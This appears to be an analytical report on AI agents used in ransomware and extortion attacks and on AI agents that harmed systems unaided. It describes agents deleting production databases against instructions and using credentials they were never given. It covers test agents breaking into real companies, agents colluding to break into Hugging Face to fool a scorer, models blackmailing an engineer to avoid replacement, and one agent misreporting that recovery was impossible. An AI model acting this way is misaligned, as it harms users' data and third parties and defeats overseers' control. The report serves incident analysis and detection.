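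Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. To choose its next step, the program sends a limited set of options to as many as four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) and takes the action that gets the most votes. If one provider cuts it off, it can continue with the others. Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos connected the program's developer to posts on forums about credit card fraud, but could not confirm that anyone had used the program in an attack. The public copy contained placeholders instead of keys for the models, so the team worked out its behaviour from the code and never saw a complete run.

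Some malware contacts an AI service without using a model to decide what to do. Decipher (2025) reports that Microsoft's researchers found one such program, SesameOp, in July 2025. It used an OpenAI service only to store and pass on commands from a human operator, who still made the decisions.

Such malware is still rare. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), Fetterman expected a boom after LAMEHUG, but about a year later he could find only roughly nine named families, including research prototypes. He then developed a search tool and found about 20 more samples with it.

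Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on customers' computers. Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware whose developer probably had a model's help in writing it. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how malware is written and not how it runs. That may be true of FunkSec, but it can't be true of a program that has a model write its code as it runs. Unit 42's data from customers' computers also stop in June 2025, two months before PromptLock became public, so they show little about later malware.

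Criminals have practical reasons to hold back from using this kind of malware. Malware that calls a commercial model has to carry or steal a key, which the provider can cancel. It also has to carry its requests, and *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that defenders can search files for both keys and requests. Malware whose code is written in advance has neither weakness and does the same thing every time. Malware with a small enough model inside it would need no key or connection, and *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* explores such models for use after a break-in. A criminal who wants a large model's judgement today can more simply run the agent on another computer and send only its commands to the victim's.

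## Extortion attacks in which an AI agent did the work

By the summer of 2025, a criminal was running an AI agent, Claude Code, on one computer to break into victims' networks, steal data and threaten to publish it, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

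### The Claude Code campaign

The criminal gave Claude Code a file of instructions that applied to every session. It contained a cover story about testing networks under official support contracts, preferred attack methods and a scheme for ranking targets. Anthropic considers the file a guide rather than a script, because the agent still decided how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands.

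The agent scanned thousands of VPN gateways, which employees use to log in remotely, and sorted the results by country and technology. Once inside a network, it collected credentials and identified the most important servers. It disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools, and when a disguise failed, it came up with others. It then copied personal, medical and financial records out of the network.

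Claude Code also analysed the stolen financial data to work out a suitable ransom, then wrote ransom notes with exact financial figures, employee counts and threats that fitted the victim's industry. The notes appeared when victims' machines started up. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and were occasionally higher, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. The agent also drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individuals whose details were in it.

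The criminal threatened to expose the victims' data instead of encrypting their files. This form of extortion suits an agent well because the agent does not have to manage a key or implement a cipher correctly. The smaller model in the Ransomware 3.0 experiment usually got the cipher wrong.

OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Anthropic's written account gives the person a larger part, describing Claude as both a consultant and an operator that provided real-time support and guidance during the break-ins. Anthropic runs the model, so it was in a good position to know what the criminal had asked for and what the agent had done. But it published simulated versions of the instructions and ransom notes, not the originals, so outsiders can't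 use the published versions to check who made which decision.

Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier, a program that recognises this type of activity in requests to the model. It also developed a second detection method and shared technical details of the attacks with partners. These measures can stop a criminal from using the service again, but they can't recover data already stolen.

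### Faster theft in 2026

Agents took on a larger share of the work over the following year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and demands payment not to leak it.

One affiliate broke into an online software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The operation also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another case, the criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and published it online to pressure the company to pay.

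The criminals also used stolen credentials to support further attacks. They took one victim's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued to attack a nonprofit organisation.

People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data in the cyber operations that Anthropic describes. All of these operations used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and says their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do such work. The safeguards may explain the absence, but criminals may also not have needed the most capable models, since they were succeeding without them.

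### JADEPUFFER

The security company Sysdig monitored machines under attack and found agents doing similar work. In May 2026 it described an intruder that took cloud credentials from a hacked programming tool, used them to find another key, and used that key to copy the contents of a database. According to Alger (2026), Sysdig's researchers concluded that AI had driven the whole attack after the initial break-in. Alger mentions no ransom demand.

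Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, reported an attack that included a ransom demand and that Sysdig believed to be the first documented case of "agentic ransomware". JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for whoever ran the operation. The attack took place in late June and began on a server running Langflow, an open-source program for building applications on language models. A known flaw, CVE-2025-3248, let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in.

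The agent searched the machine for keys to AI services, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords. It copied Langflow's own database, then looked for other services on the internal network. It found a file store that still had its default password and took a file of credentials from it. It also set up a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

The agent then used the Langflow machine to attack a separate production server that was also open to the internet. This server ran a MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba service that programs use to look up their settings and find one another. The agent logged in to the database with the password for its most powerful account. It attacked Nacos through a flaw from 2021 and a default signing key that had been public since 2020, and used its database access to add an administrator account. It spent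 about eight minutes testing whether it could get from the database into the underlying machine.

Next, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records with a function built into MySQL, and deleted the originals and their history. As in TrendAI's test on PostgreSQL, the database provided everything needed for the encryption. The agent created a new table for its ransom note, which gave a Bitcoin address and an email contact. Two minutes later it added the number of records to the note.

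The agent then deleted entire databases. In code comments, it ranked the databases by return on investment and claimed that the data had already been copied to another server. Clark found no evidence of such a copy, so the agent's comment is the only evidence that data was stolen from these databases.

### The missing key

The program generated a random encryption key, printed it once and did not save it or send it anywhere. Clark therefore concludes that paying the ransom could not have restored the configuration records, which in practice made the attack a wiper despite its ransom note.

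Clark's conclusion may be slightly too strong. The key may have survived in the agent's log on the attacker's side, or in the victim's database log if the server recorded commands. But an attacker who did not know the key was in a log could not have sold it, and no key would bring back the databases that the agent deleted outright.

### The return with ENCFORGE

JADEPUFFER came back to the same Langflow server in July, after Sysdig had published its first report. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a new program, ENCFORGE, that encrypts about 180 types of file. Many of these types are common in AI development, such as those for training datasets, trained models' parameters, and the indexes that applications use to search documents by meaning. The program's help text shows how to add more file types, and its examples are also AI model formats.

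ENCFORGE avoids the earlier mistake with the key by using hybrid encryption with a public key built into the program. The note gives the victim seven days to make contact before the attacker deletes the private key. ENCFORGE cannot send data over a network, and Clark saw no sign of data theft during the session, so the attacker could only threaten to withhold the key.

Langflow was running in a container, and the agent tried and failed to download ENCFORGE there. It then spent about five and a half minutes writing and revising scripts meant to break out of the container, copy ENCFORGE onto the host machine and start it. Clark regards this as further evidence of an agent that diagnoses its own failures.

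Details in Clark's report make the diagnosis look less impressive. The attacker's server had the program under a slightly different name from the one the agent requested, so the request would have failed even without any other problem. The agent built an elaborate way to get a file out of the container, although its own check had just shown that the file wasn't there. The final script would have counted the encrypted files, but Clark doesn't report a count.

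Clark estimates that rebuilding a customised model for business use costs between $75,000 and $500,000. A model is stored in files, and a backup restores them like any others, so Clark's claim that encrypted models often cannot be restored from backups as business files can is misleading. Elsewhere in the report, Clark acknowledges that a backup would return an organisation to the date it was made. An organisation that had kept no separate copy would bear the full cost, and the lack of a copy may well be common with files this large.

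### What Sysdig could see

The Langflow server was probably a honeypot, a machine that researchers leave open to attack so that they can record what intruders do. Clark never says so outright, but the first report describes a stolen file as sitting "inside the jail" and refers to text "planted" for the agent to read. The server also still had the same flaw when JADEPUFFER returned, although a customer would probably have fixed it after Sysdig published a warning about it.

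Clark describes the database server as a victim's production system. Sysdig knew about the attack on it from code the agent had run on the Langflow machine. That code included the commands for encrypting and deleting data, but Clark does not describe anyone inspecting the server afterwards. The agent's later steps depended on the results of earlier ones, so the damage was probably real. Its extent is less certain, because the figure of 1,342 records appears in the agent's own ransom note.

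The evidence of damage from ENCFORGE is even weaker. If the Langflow server was a honeypot, no business lost a model there, and Clark names no other machine on which the program ran. A label in one of the agent's scripts suggested to Clark that the operator was tracking several targets. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes the harm as "realized", which Sysdig's report does not support.

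### Whether a person directed the attack

Early coverage presented JADEPUFFER as an attack carried out without people. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) said there was "no human at the keyboard". HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* notes that some reports went further and described an attack without any human oversight.

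Clark corrected the broader claim within days, saying in an interview for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. Sysdig's narrower claim was that a model, not a person, made the decisions during the attack.

The best evidence for that is how quickly the agent repaired a failed login. It had added its own administrator account to Nacos, but at 19:34:36 the new password didn't work. Clark thinks the stored password record may have been blank because a separate program had failed to produce it. After 12 seconds, the agent tried a default account and prepared a simpler password. After 31 seconds, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account and recreated it by a different method. The login succeeded 11 seconds later.

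A person could hardly have read the error, found the cause and written that code in 31 seconds. A conventional script can react even faster, but only to faults its programmer anticipated. The agent dealt with several different faults. For example, when links between databases blocked a deletion, it switched off the check that enforced them, deleted the database and switched the check back on. Even at that speed, a person could have been watching the agent or approving its steps with a keystroke.

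Roey Eliyahu of Salt Security also concludes, in ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, that defenders now have seconds rather than hours between the first warning and serious damage. That may be true of a single repair, but the JADEPUFFER agent spent eight minutes just looking for a way out of the database, and any of its earlier steps could have raised an alarm.

The comments in the code are good evidence that a model wrote it. People rarely explain their reasoning in a short program they will use only once, but models routinely do. The comments are weak evidence of who chose to run the code, since a person can ask a chatbot for a program and run it by hand. But a person is unlikely to have done that here, because there were more than 600 separate pieces of code in a short period.

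Sysdig also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the agent read text planted on the machine and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. A fixed script could not do that, though a person could. Together with the speed of the repairs, this is strong evidence that a model was reading the results and choosing what to do next. The evidence would be stronger if Clark had revealed the text or the action it led to.

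The database password is harder to explain if the agent acted independently. Clark reports only that its origin is unknown and that Sysdig did not see the agent collect it from the victim. CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in, and HSToday attributes the same explanation to Clark. An agent could also have found it in a session that Sysdig did not record. In either case, the agent already had the most powerful password in the attack that Sysdig observed, so that attack does not show an agent gaining access to a well-protected database.

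Sysdig never saw the agent's configuration. The operator might have given it a single sentence, or a detailed plan with the victim's address, the order of the steps and the wording of the ransom note. The attack could look much the same to the victim in either case. It also isn't known which model the agent used. CyberScoop reported evidence of several, based on keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. According to InternetUA, Clark later explained that the agent had stolen those keys from the Langflow server, and that they were not evidence of which model it used.

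The Bitcoin address in the first note is a standard example in technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions, and Clark could not determine whether the operator controlled it. The email address looked equally doubtful at first, because it appeared in no database of known criminals.

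That email address later appeared again in ENCFORGE. A model inventing an address would be unlikely to produce the same one twice, so the reuse suggests that a person chose it or at least kept it. It is far more likely that one operator, who still wanted to be paid, was behind both attacks than that an imitator copied the address after Sysdig published it. Both attacks came from the same IP address, and an imitator would have had little reason to send victims to someone else's mailbox.

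Aaron Walton, a researcher at the security company Expel, objected to reports that treated the model as the attacker. In comments published in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he argues that the operator directed the model and was probably an amateur, because they let the agent encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the key and did not supply their own Bitcoin address. The point about the key is convincing, but the claim about the address goes further than Sysdig's evidence, which does not establish who owns the wallet.

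Walton's objection is also relevant to Clark's claim that anyone who can afford to run an agent can now run a ransomware operation. The June attack suggests that an unskilled person can use an agent to destroy a poorly protected database, but it does not show that they can make money from it. Paying would not have recovered the victim's data, and the payment might have gone to a stranger. ENCFORGE would fix the first problem, but Clark does not establish who wrote it or how much a model helped.

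Heath Renfrow of the recovery company Fenix24 thinks the argument matters little to victims, who face stolen credentials and lost data either way. Muncaster quotes his advice that organisations should not concentrate only on whether an attacker uses AI. That is sensible advice for protecting a network, since the JADEPUFFER agent relied on old flaws and default passwords. The distinction still matters to investigators, because somebody rented the servers and chose the victim, and that person can be caught.

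On the available evidence, a model very probably chose and carried out most of the technical steps in the June attack, while a person chose the victim and prepared the operation. How closely the person's instructions controlled the model is unknown. By August, the notes to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an episode with Clark and another Sysdig researcher, described the attack as "one of the first" of its kind and mentioned a threat actor's direction. That wording fits the evidence better than the July headlines.

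### The 3AM attack on schools

In November 2026 the security company Bitdefender published its investigation of an attack that it attributes to a person and an AI model working together. The attacker was an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group, meaning someone who carries out attacks with the group's encryption program. The affiliate broke into a school in the UK and then reached other schools connected to it. Apart from the encryption program and a few publicly available hacking tools, the attack used software that comes with Windows.

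Baciu found the first signs of an AI model in the attacker's commands. One command tried to connect to the schools' backup software using details that did not match the manufacturer's manual, a typical mistake for a model relying on its training data. The attacker's scripts also labelled their output and went through numbered revisions.

The main evidence that an AI agent did the work is the timing of the commands. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged after 41 seconds and changed one part of it 49 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the attacker rewrote the command for an older tool. Over nine retries the delay ranged from 40 to 101 seconds, whatever the size of the change. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small correction.

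The pauses between tasks were longer. Before that series of retries, the commands were simpler and came two to sixteen minutes apart, long enough for a person to read the results and decide what to do. Baciu interprets this to mean that a person chose each new task and a model worked on it until it succeeded.

The attacker's method of reaching the other schools would fit this division of labour. Each school's accounts belonged to a separate domain, a directory that controls who can log in to which machines. The attacker created trusts between the domains so an account from one could log in to another. Setting up a trust takes many small steps in the right order on both sides, and most of the work is reading error messages and trying again. Baciu offers this as an interpretation.

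Nine retries are a small sample, and a skilled attacker might have had alternative commands ready to paste. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer, so it could not identify the model or tell whether the model sent its commands directly. Baciu acknowledges that a person may have been copying results into a chatbot and pasting its answers back. The delays were long enough for that. When JADEPUFFER repaired the failed login, its steps were only 11 to 19 seconds apart, which would have been very fast for someone working by hand. The evidence that the agent ran on its own is therefore stronger for JADEPUFFER than for the attack on the schools.

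The table shows how the work was probably divided in each case.

| Case | Steps a person took | Steps a model took | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code campaign, 2025 | Wrote the standing instructions, the cover story and the scheme for ranking targets | Scanned for weak systems, collected credentials, stole and analysed data, proposed ransoms and wrote the notes | How often the person intervened during a break-in |
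| ShinyHunters affiliate's theft from a software provider, 2026 | Probably set the target and reviewed the stolen data, as people did in Anthropic's other cases | Nearly all of the work, according to Anthropic | Which decisions the person made along the way |
| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | Chose the victim and provided the servers | Searched for credentials, took over Nacos, encrypted records, deleted databases and wrote the note | Where the database password came from, how detailed the instructions were and who owned the Bitcoin wallet |
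| JADEPUFFER with ENCFORGE, July 2026 | Probably supplied ENCFORGE and the contact address | Searched for credentials and wrote scripts to break out of the container and start ENCFORGE | Who wrote ENCFORGE and whether it encrypted anything |
| 3AM attack on schools, September 2026 | Probably chose each new task | Probably rewrote commands that had failed | Which model it was and whether a person copied its commands across |

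## Harm without an attacker

In the JADEPUFFER and 3AM attacks, a person chose the victim. A misdirected agent does harm that nobody asked for, and the elements of ransomware have appeared separately in such cases. Agents have destroyed their users' data and used credentials they were not given, and in staged tests models have resorted to blackmail.

When an agent causes this kind of harm without an attacker, there are three possible explanations. It may have made a mistake about a fact, such as which database it was connected to. It may have overreached, taking a step because it helped with the task, despite having good reason to treat that step as forbidden. Or it may have used deliberate leverage, harming or threatening someone to change their behaviour, as a ransomware operator would. One incident can involve more than one of these.

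### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent deleted his production database, which held the live data, although he had told it not to change any code without permission.

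The agent did not need a stolen key to delete the data, because Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction and the agent kept its access to the live database throughout. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones. According to Fortune (2025), it also improved its rollback system, which returns an application to an earlier state, and developed a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking live code.

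The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The agent's claim was the opposite of the false promise of recovery in a wiper's ransom note, but an owner who believes either one can lose the data.

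Lemkin's instruction was explicit, so the deletion looks more like overreach than a misunderstanding. The false statement about the rollback may have been a simple error. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. A few days later, Vanlightly came across another case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was only trying it out.

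The PocketOS case of April 2026 also involved a credential. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, describes the case in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it through a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

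The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it hit a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the job. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it could also be used to delete production volumes. PocketOS had not realised this, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* Railway did not ask for confirmation of the deletion.

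Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, which lacked the reservations and customer sign-ups the company needed for the weekend. Railway later restored the lost data from off-site backups, which the agent could not reach.

The agent overreached when it searched for a token, because nobody had given it that credential for the job. Destroying live data was more likely a mistake, since a job in staging gives an agent no reason to do so. The Verge cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot itself. By the four questions for judging a case, both databases were as a wiper would have left them, with no decryption key and no ransom demand, until someone restored a copy.

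### Keys from outside the task

Opus 4.6 had shown signs of this behaviour before the PocketOS deletion. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* quotes a warning in the model's February 2026 system card that it could be "overly agentic" in coding and computer use, taking risky actions without asking first. The American Bazaar describes two episodes from testing. In one, the model used another user's GitHub access token. In the other, it found a Slack token in its environment and used it on systems the model was not supposed to reach.

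An agent can also exceed its authority without a stray token. TechRepublic's article describes tests in which a gym's server did not check whether users owned the records they asked to act on. Opus 4.6 exploited the flaw in nine of ten tests.

Instructions may encourage such behaviour. In one test, Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending machine business. Its prompt said that only its final bank balance counted and that it should do "what it takes" to maximise profits. Anthropic was not certain how much this wording influenced the model, but advised developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling it to focus on one narrow measure of success.

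The behaviour continued after Opus 4.6. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model recognises these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. If that is right, the actions are overreach rather than mistakes. However, system cards describe tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't show how often a customer's agent would act this way.

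### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

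- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users, read their data and deleted an account.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies that were checking new packages. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.
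- **An internal research model** broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** found a password on an outsider's machine, used it to gain administrator access and collected more credentials. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and had tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up did not work.

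Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the real systems they attacked were part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation and now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

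In a rebuilt version of the exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the older Mythos 5. Each time the newer models did this, they had first written that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do this to a real company.

The PocketOS agent searched for a token during ordinary programming work, so the milder form of this behaviour does occur outside security tests. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, and that is plausible for a break-in lasting many hours.

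### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest known case also began as a security test. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and discussed how to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

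These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning.

The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that could not be solved as intended. To pass, an agent had to submit a secret piece of text as proof that it had broken into its target. The agents had worked out how to produce that text without a break-in, but they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained this way. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the program worked so that they could fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never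 turned on such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the text they already had.

The investigators had AI agents sort the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 sought shared infrastructure or credentials. The categories overlap, and the investigators had no time to check the sorting in detail. The main motive was understanding the scoring program for about 60% of the 100 and stealing solutions for about 30%, though Wijk and colleagues say the two are often hard to separate. But in July, before this investigation, The Decoder had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

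OpenAI reports that one of the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The agents later obtained credentials for Hugging Face's own production systems, accessed a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

This was overreach on a large scale. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical. One acknowledged the problem but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". But one agent refused to take part, another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. The investigators found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none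 did.

OpenAI limited *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* to events up to 13 July and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to all of this, and one argued that the report should not be called independent. These are good reasons to suspect that the investigation missed things. They cast less doubt on the finding that the agents knowingly exceeded their task, because the report quotes the agents' own reasoning.

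Another reader blamed ExploitGym, citing an estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for another way to get a passing score, but it doesn't explain why so few agents stopped before entering someone else's system.

### Blackmail in a staged company

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's agents broke into systems to threaten anyone. The evidence that models will use coercion comes from tests with invented companies and people. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes an early test from the Claude 4 system card. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

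In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 leading models from several developers. beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces the company's description of the design. The researchers gave each model a harmless business goal at a fictional company, where it could send emails on its own and read sensitive information. They then created a conflict, either by planning to replace the model with an updated version or by changing the company's direction so that it clashed with the model's goal.

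Models from every developer tested acted against the company in at least some cases. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models. Some models leaked defence blueprints, and in extreme scenarios some chose actions that could have led to a person's death.

The blackmail resembled the threat to publish stolen data in double extortion. The model did not need to encrypt anything because it had private information, a person who could meet its demand, and a way to send that person a threat.

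One objection is that the scenarios were contrived. Anthropic acknowledges in *Agentic Misalignment* that it deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals. Few AI office assistants will find both a notice of their own replacement and a compromising secret in the same mailbox. The 96% rate in such a test is therefore not the probability that an agent would blackmail someone at work.

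Anthropic replies that the tests were meant to find dangerous behaviour before it caused real harm. The models generally preferred ethical options when they had any, but safety training did not reliably prevent dangerous behaviour when they had none. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

That defence has since become stronger, because OpenAI accidentally gave many agents a goal with no legitimate way to reach it, which had been the most artificial feature of the tests. Those agents responded by hacking, not blackmail, so the episode supports the tests' design more than the blackmail rates they reported.

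The rates are also for models from 2025. In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic ranks Mythos 5 ahead of most earlier Claude models, including Opus 4, in its tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. This general improvement can't be converted into a new blackmail rate.

### Encryption for leverage

None of the agents in these incidents and tests encrypted data and demanded something in return for the key. The Replit and PocketOS agents destroyed data but demanded nothing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took credentials to learn how to pass a test. In Anthropic's staged companies, models made threats using secrets they had read in emails.

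These cases are too few to show that ransomware-like behaviour has never occurred without an attacker. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents and found none as severe as the four already known. However, the search looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that encrypted files inside a closed test environment.

Agents can also be expected to hold data hostage less often than they delete it or misuse credentials, because deleting a volume or using a token can get them past an obstacle directly. Holding data hostage helps only if a person stands in the way, can grant what the agent wants, and is likely to give in. Anthropic's blackmail tests included such a person. A test that gave the model write access to the company's files instead of that person's secret would show whether models treat encryption as an alternative to blackmail.

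Accidental encryption needs none of these conditions. The agent only has to misunderstand an instruction or lose a key, as in the bookkeeper's folder example.

### Telling mistake, overreach and leverage apart

Investigators can test an explanation for the harm by rerunning the model from just before it happened, with one change to its input. Anthropic did this for break-ins by its models, and the results distinguish two cases that look the same from outside.

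Opus 4.7 took action against the real company in about 69% of unmodified reruns. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, because the model already treated it as real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all the reruns where the model still acted, it only read data. An explicit note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model had apparently made a careless mistake about permission, since its reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

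Mythos 5 reacted differently. Just before the model committed to the malicious package, Anthropic added signs that the internet connection was real. The signs raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without them. Continuing after acknowledging the risk is overreaching. Only a flat statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

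A mistake can also result from overreach. During the original run, Mythos 5 described almost none of the evidence it met as a sign that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task. An investigator who finds a false statement in an agent's reasoning therefore can't assume that the statement caused the harm.

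No comparable experiment exists here for encryption, but the same method would apply. The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | What the agent's log would probably contain | What a rerun should show |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A false statement that the harmful step depends on | Correcting the fact stops the agent |
| Overreach | A search for a way past an obstacle, sometimes with a remark that the step is out of bounds | Correcting facts changes little, but giving the agent a legitimate way to finish the task stops it |
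| Leverage | A demand or threat tied to a person's decision, and usually a saved key | The agent stops if nobody is able to grant what it wants |

Whether an agent kept the encryption key is useful but not conclusive evidence of whether it intended extortion. An agent that intends to bargain with encrypted data has to keep the key, while one that encrypts a folder by accident may well lose it. But a missing key does not rule out extortion, since the JADEPUFFER agent left a ransom note and failed to save its key.

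An agent's later explanation of its actions is much weaker evidence. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation to access the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when it was told that no operator would read the reply. Crane writes that the PocketOS agent "confessed in writing", but such a confession may depend as much on how the agent was questioned as on what led it to delete the data.

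Reruns also require access to the model. OpenAI had withdrawn the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, even from its own researchers. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, so their account of its motives rests on what the agents wrote at the time. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including how training produced the motives. The Decoder reports that METR would prefer independent researchers to investigate.

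## Detecting an agent that encrypts or steals

Rerunning a model can explain damage after it happens, but a detector has to catch it while most of the data is still readable or before anyone uses the stolen key. Ransomware detectors check for code that matches known malware, files that change unusually fast, changes to decoy files that nobody has a reason to touch, and written data that looks random. Some of these methods miss an agent that works through approved tools.

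### Measuring randomness

Encrypted data has no visible pattern. A detector can measure this by counting how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. If p_i is the share of bytes with the value i, the Shannon entropy of the data in bits per byte is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

A file that repeats a single byte has a Shannon entropy of 0 bits per byte. A file that uses four byte values equally often has an entropy of 2, and one that uses all 256 equally often has the maximum, 8. A large file encrypted with a good cipher comes very close to 8.

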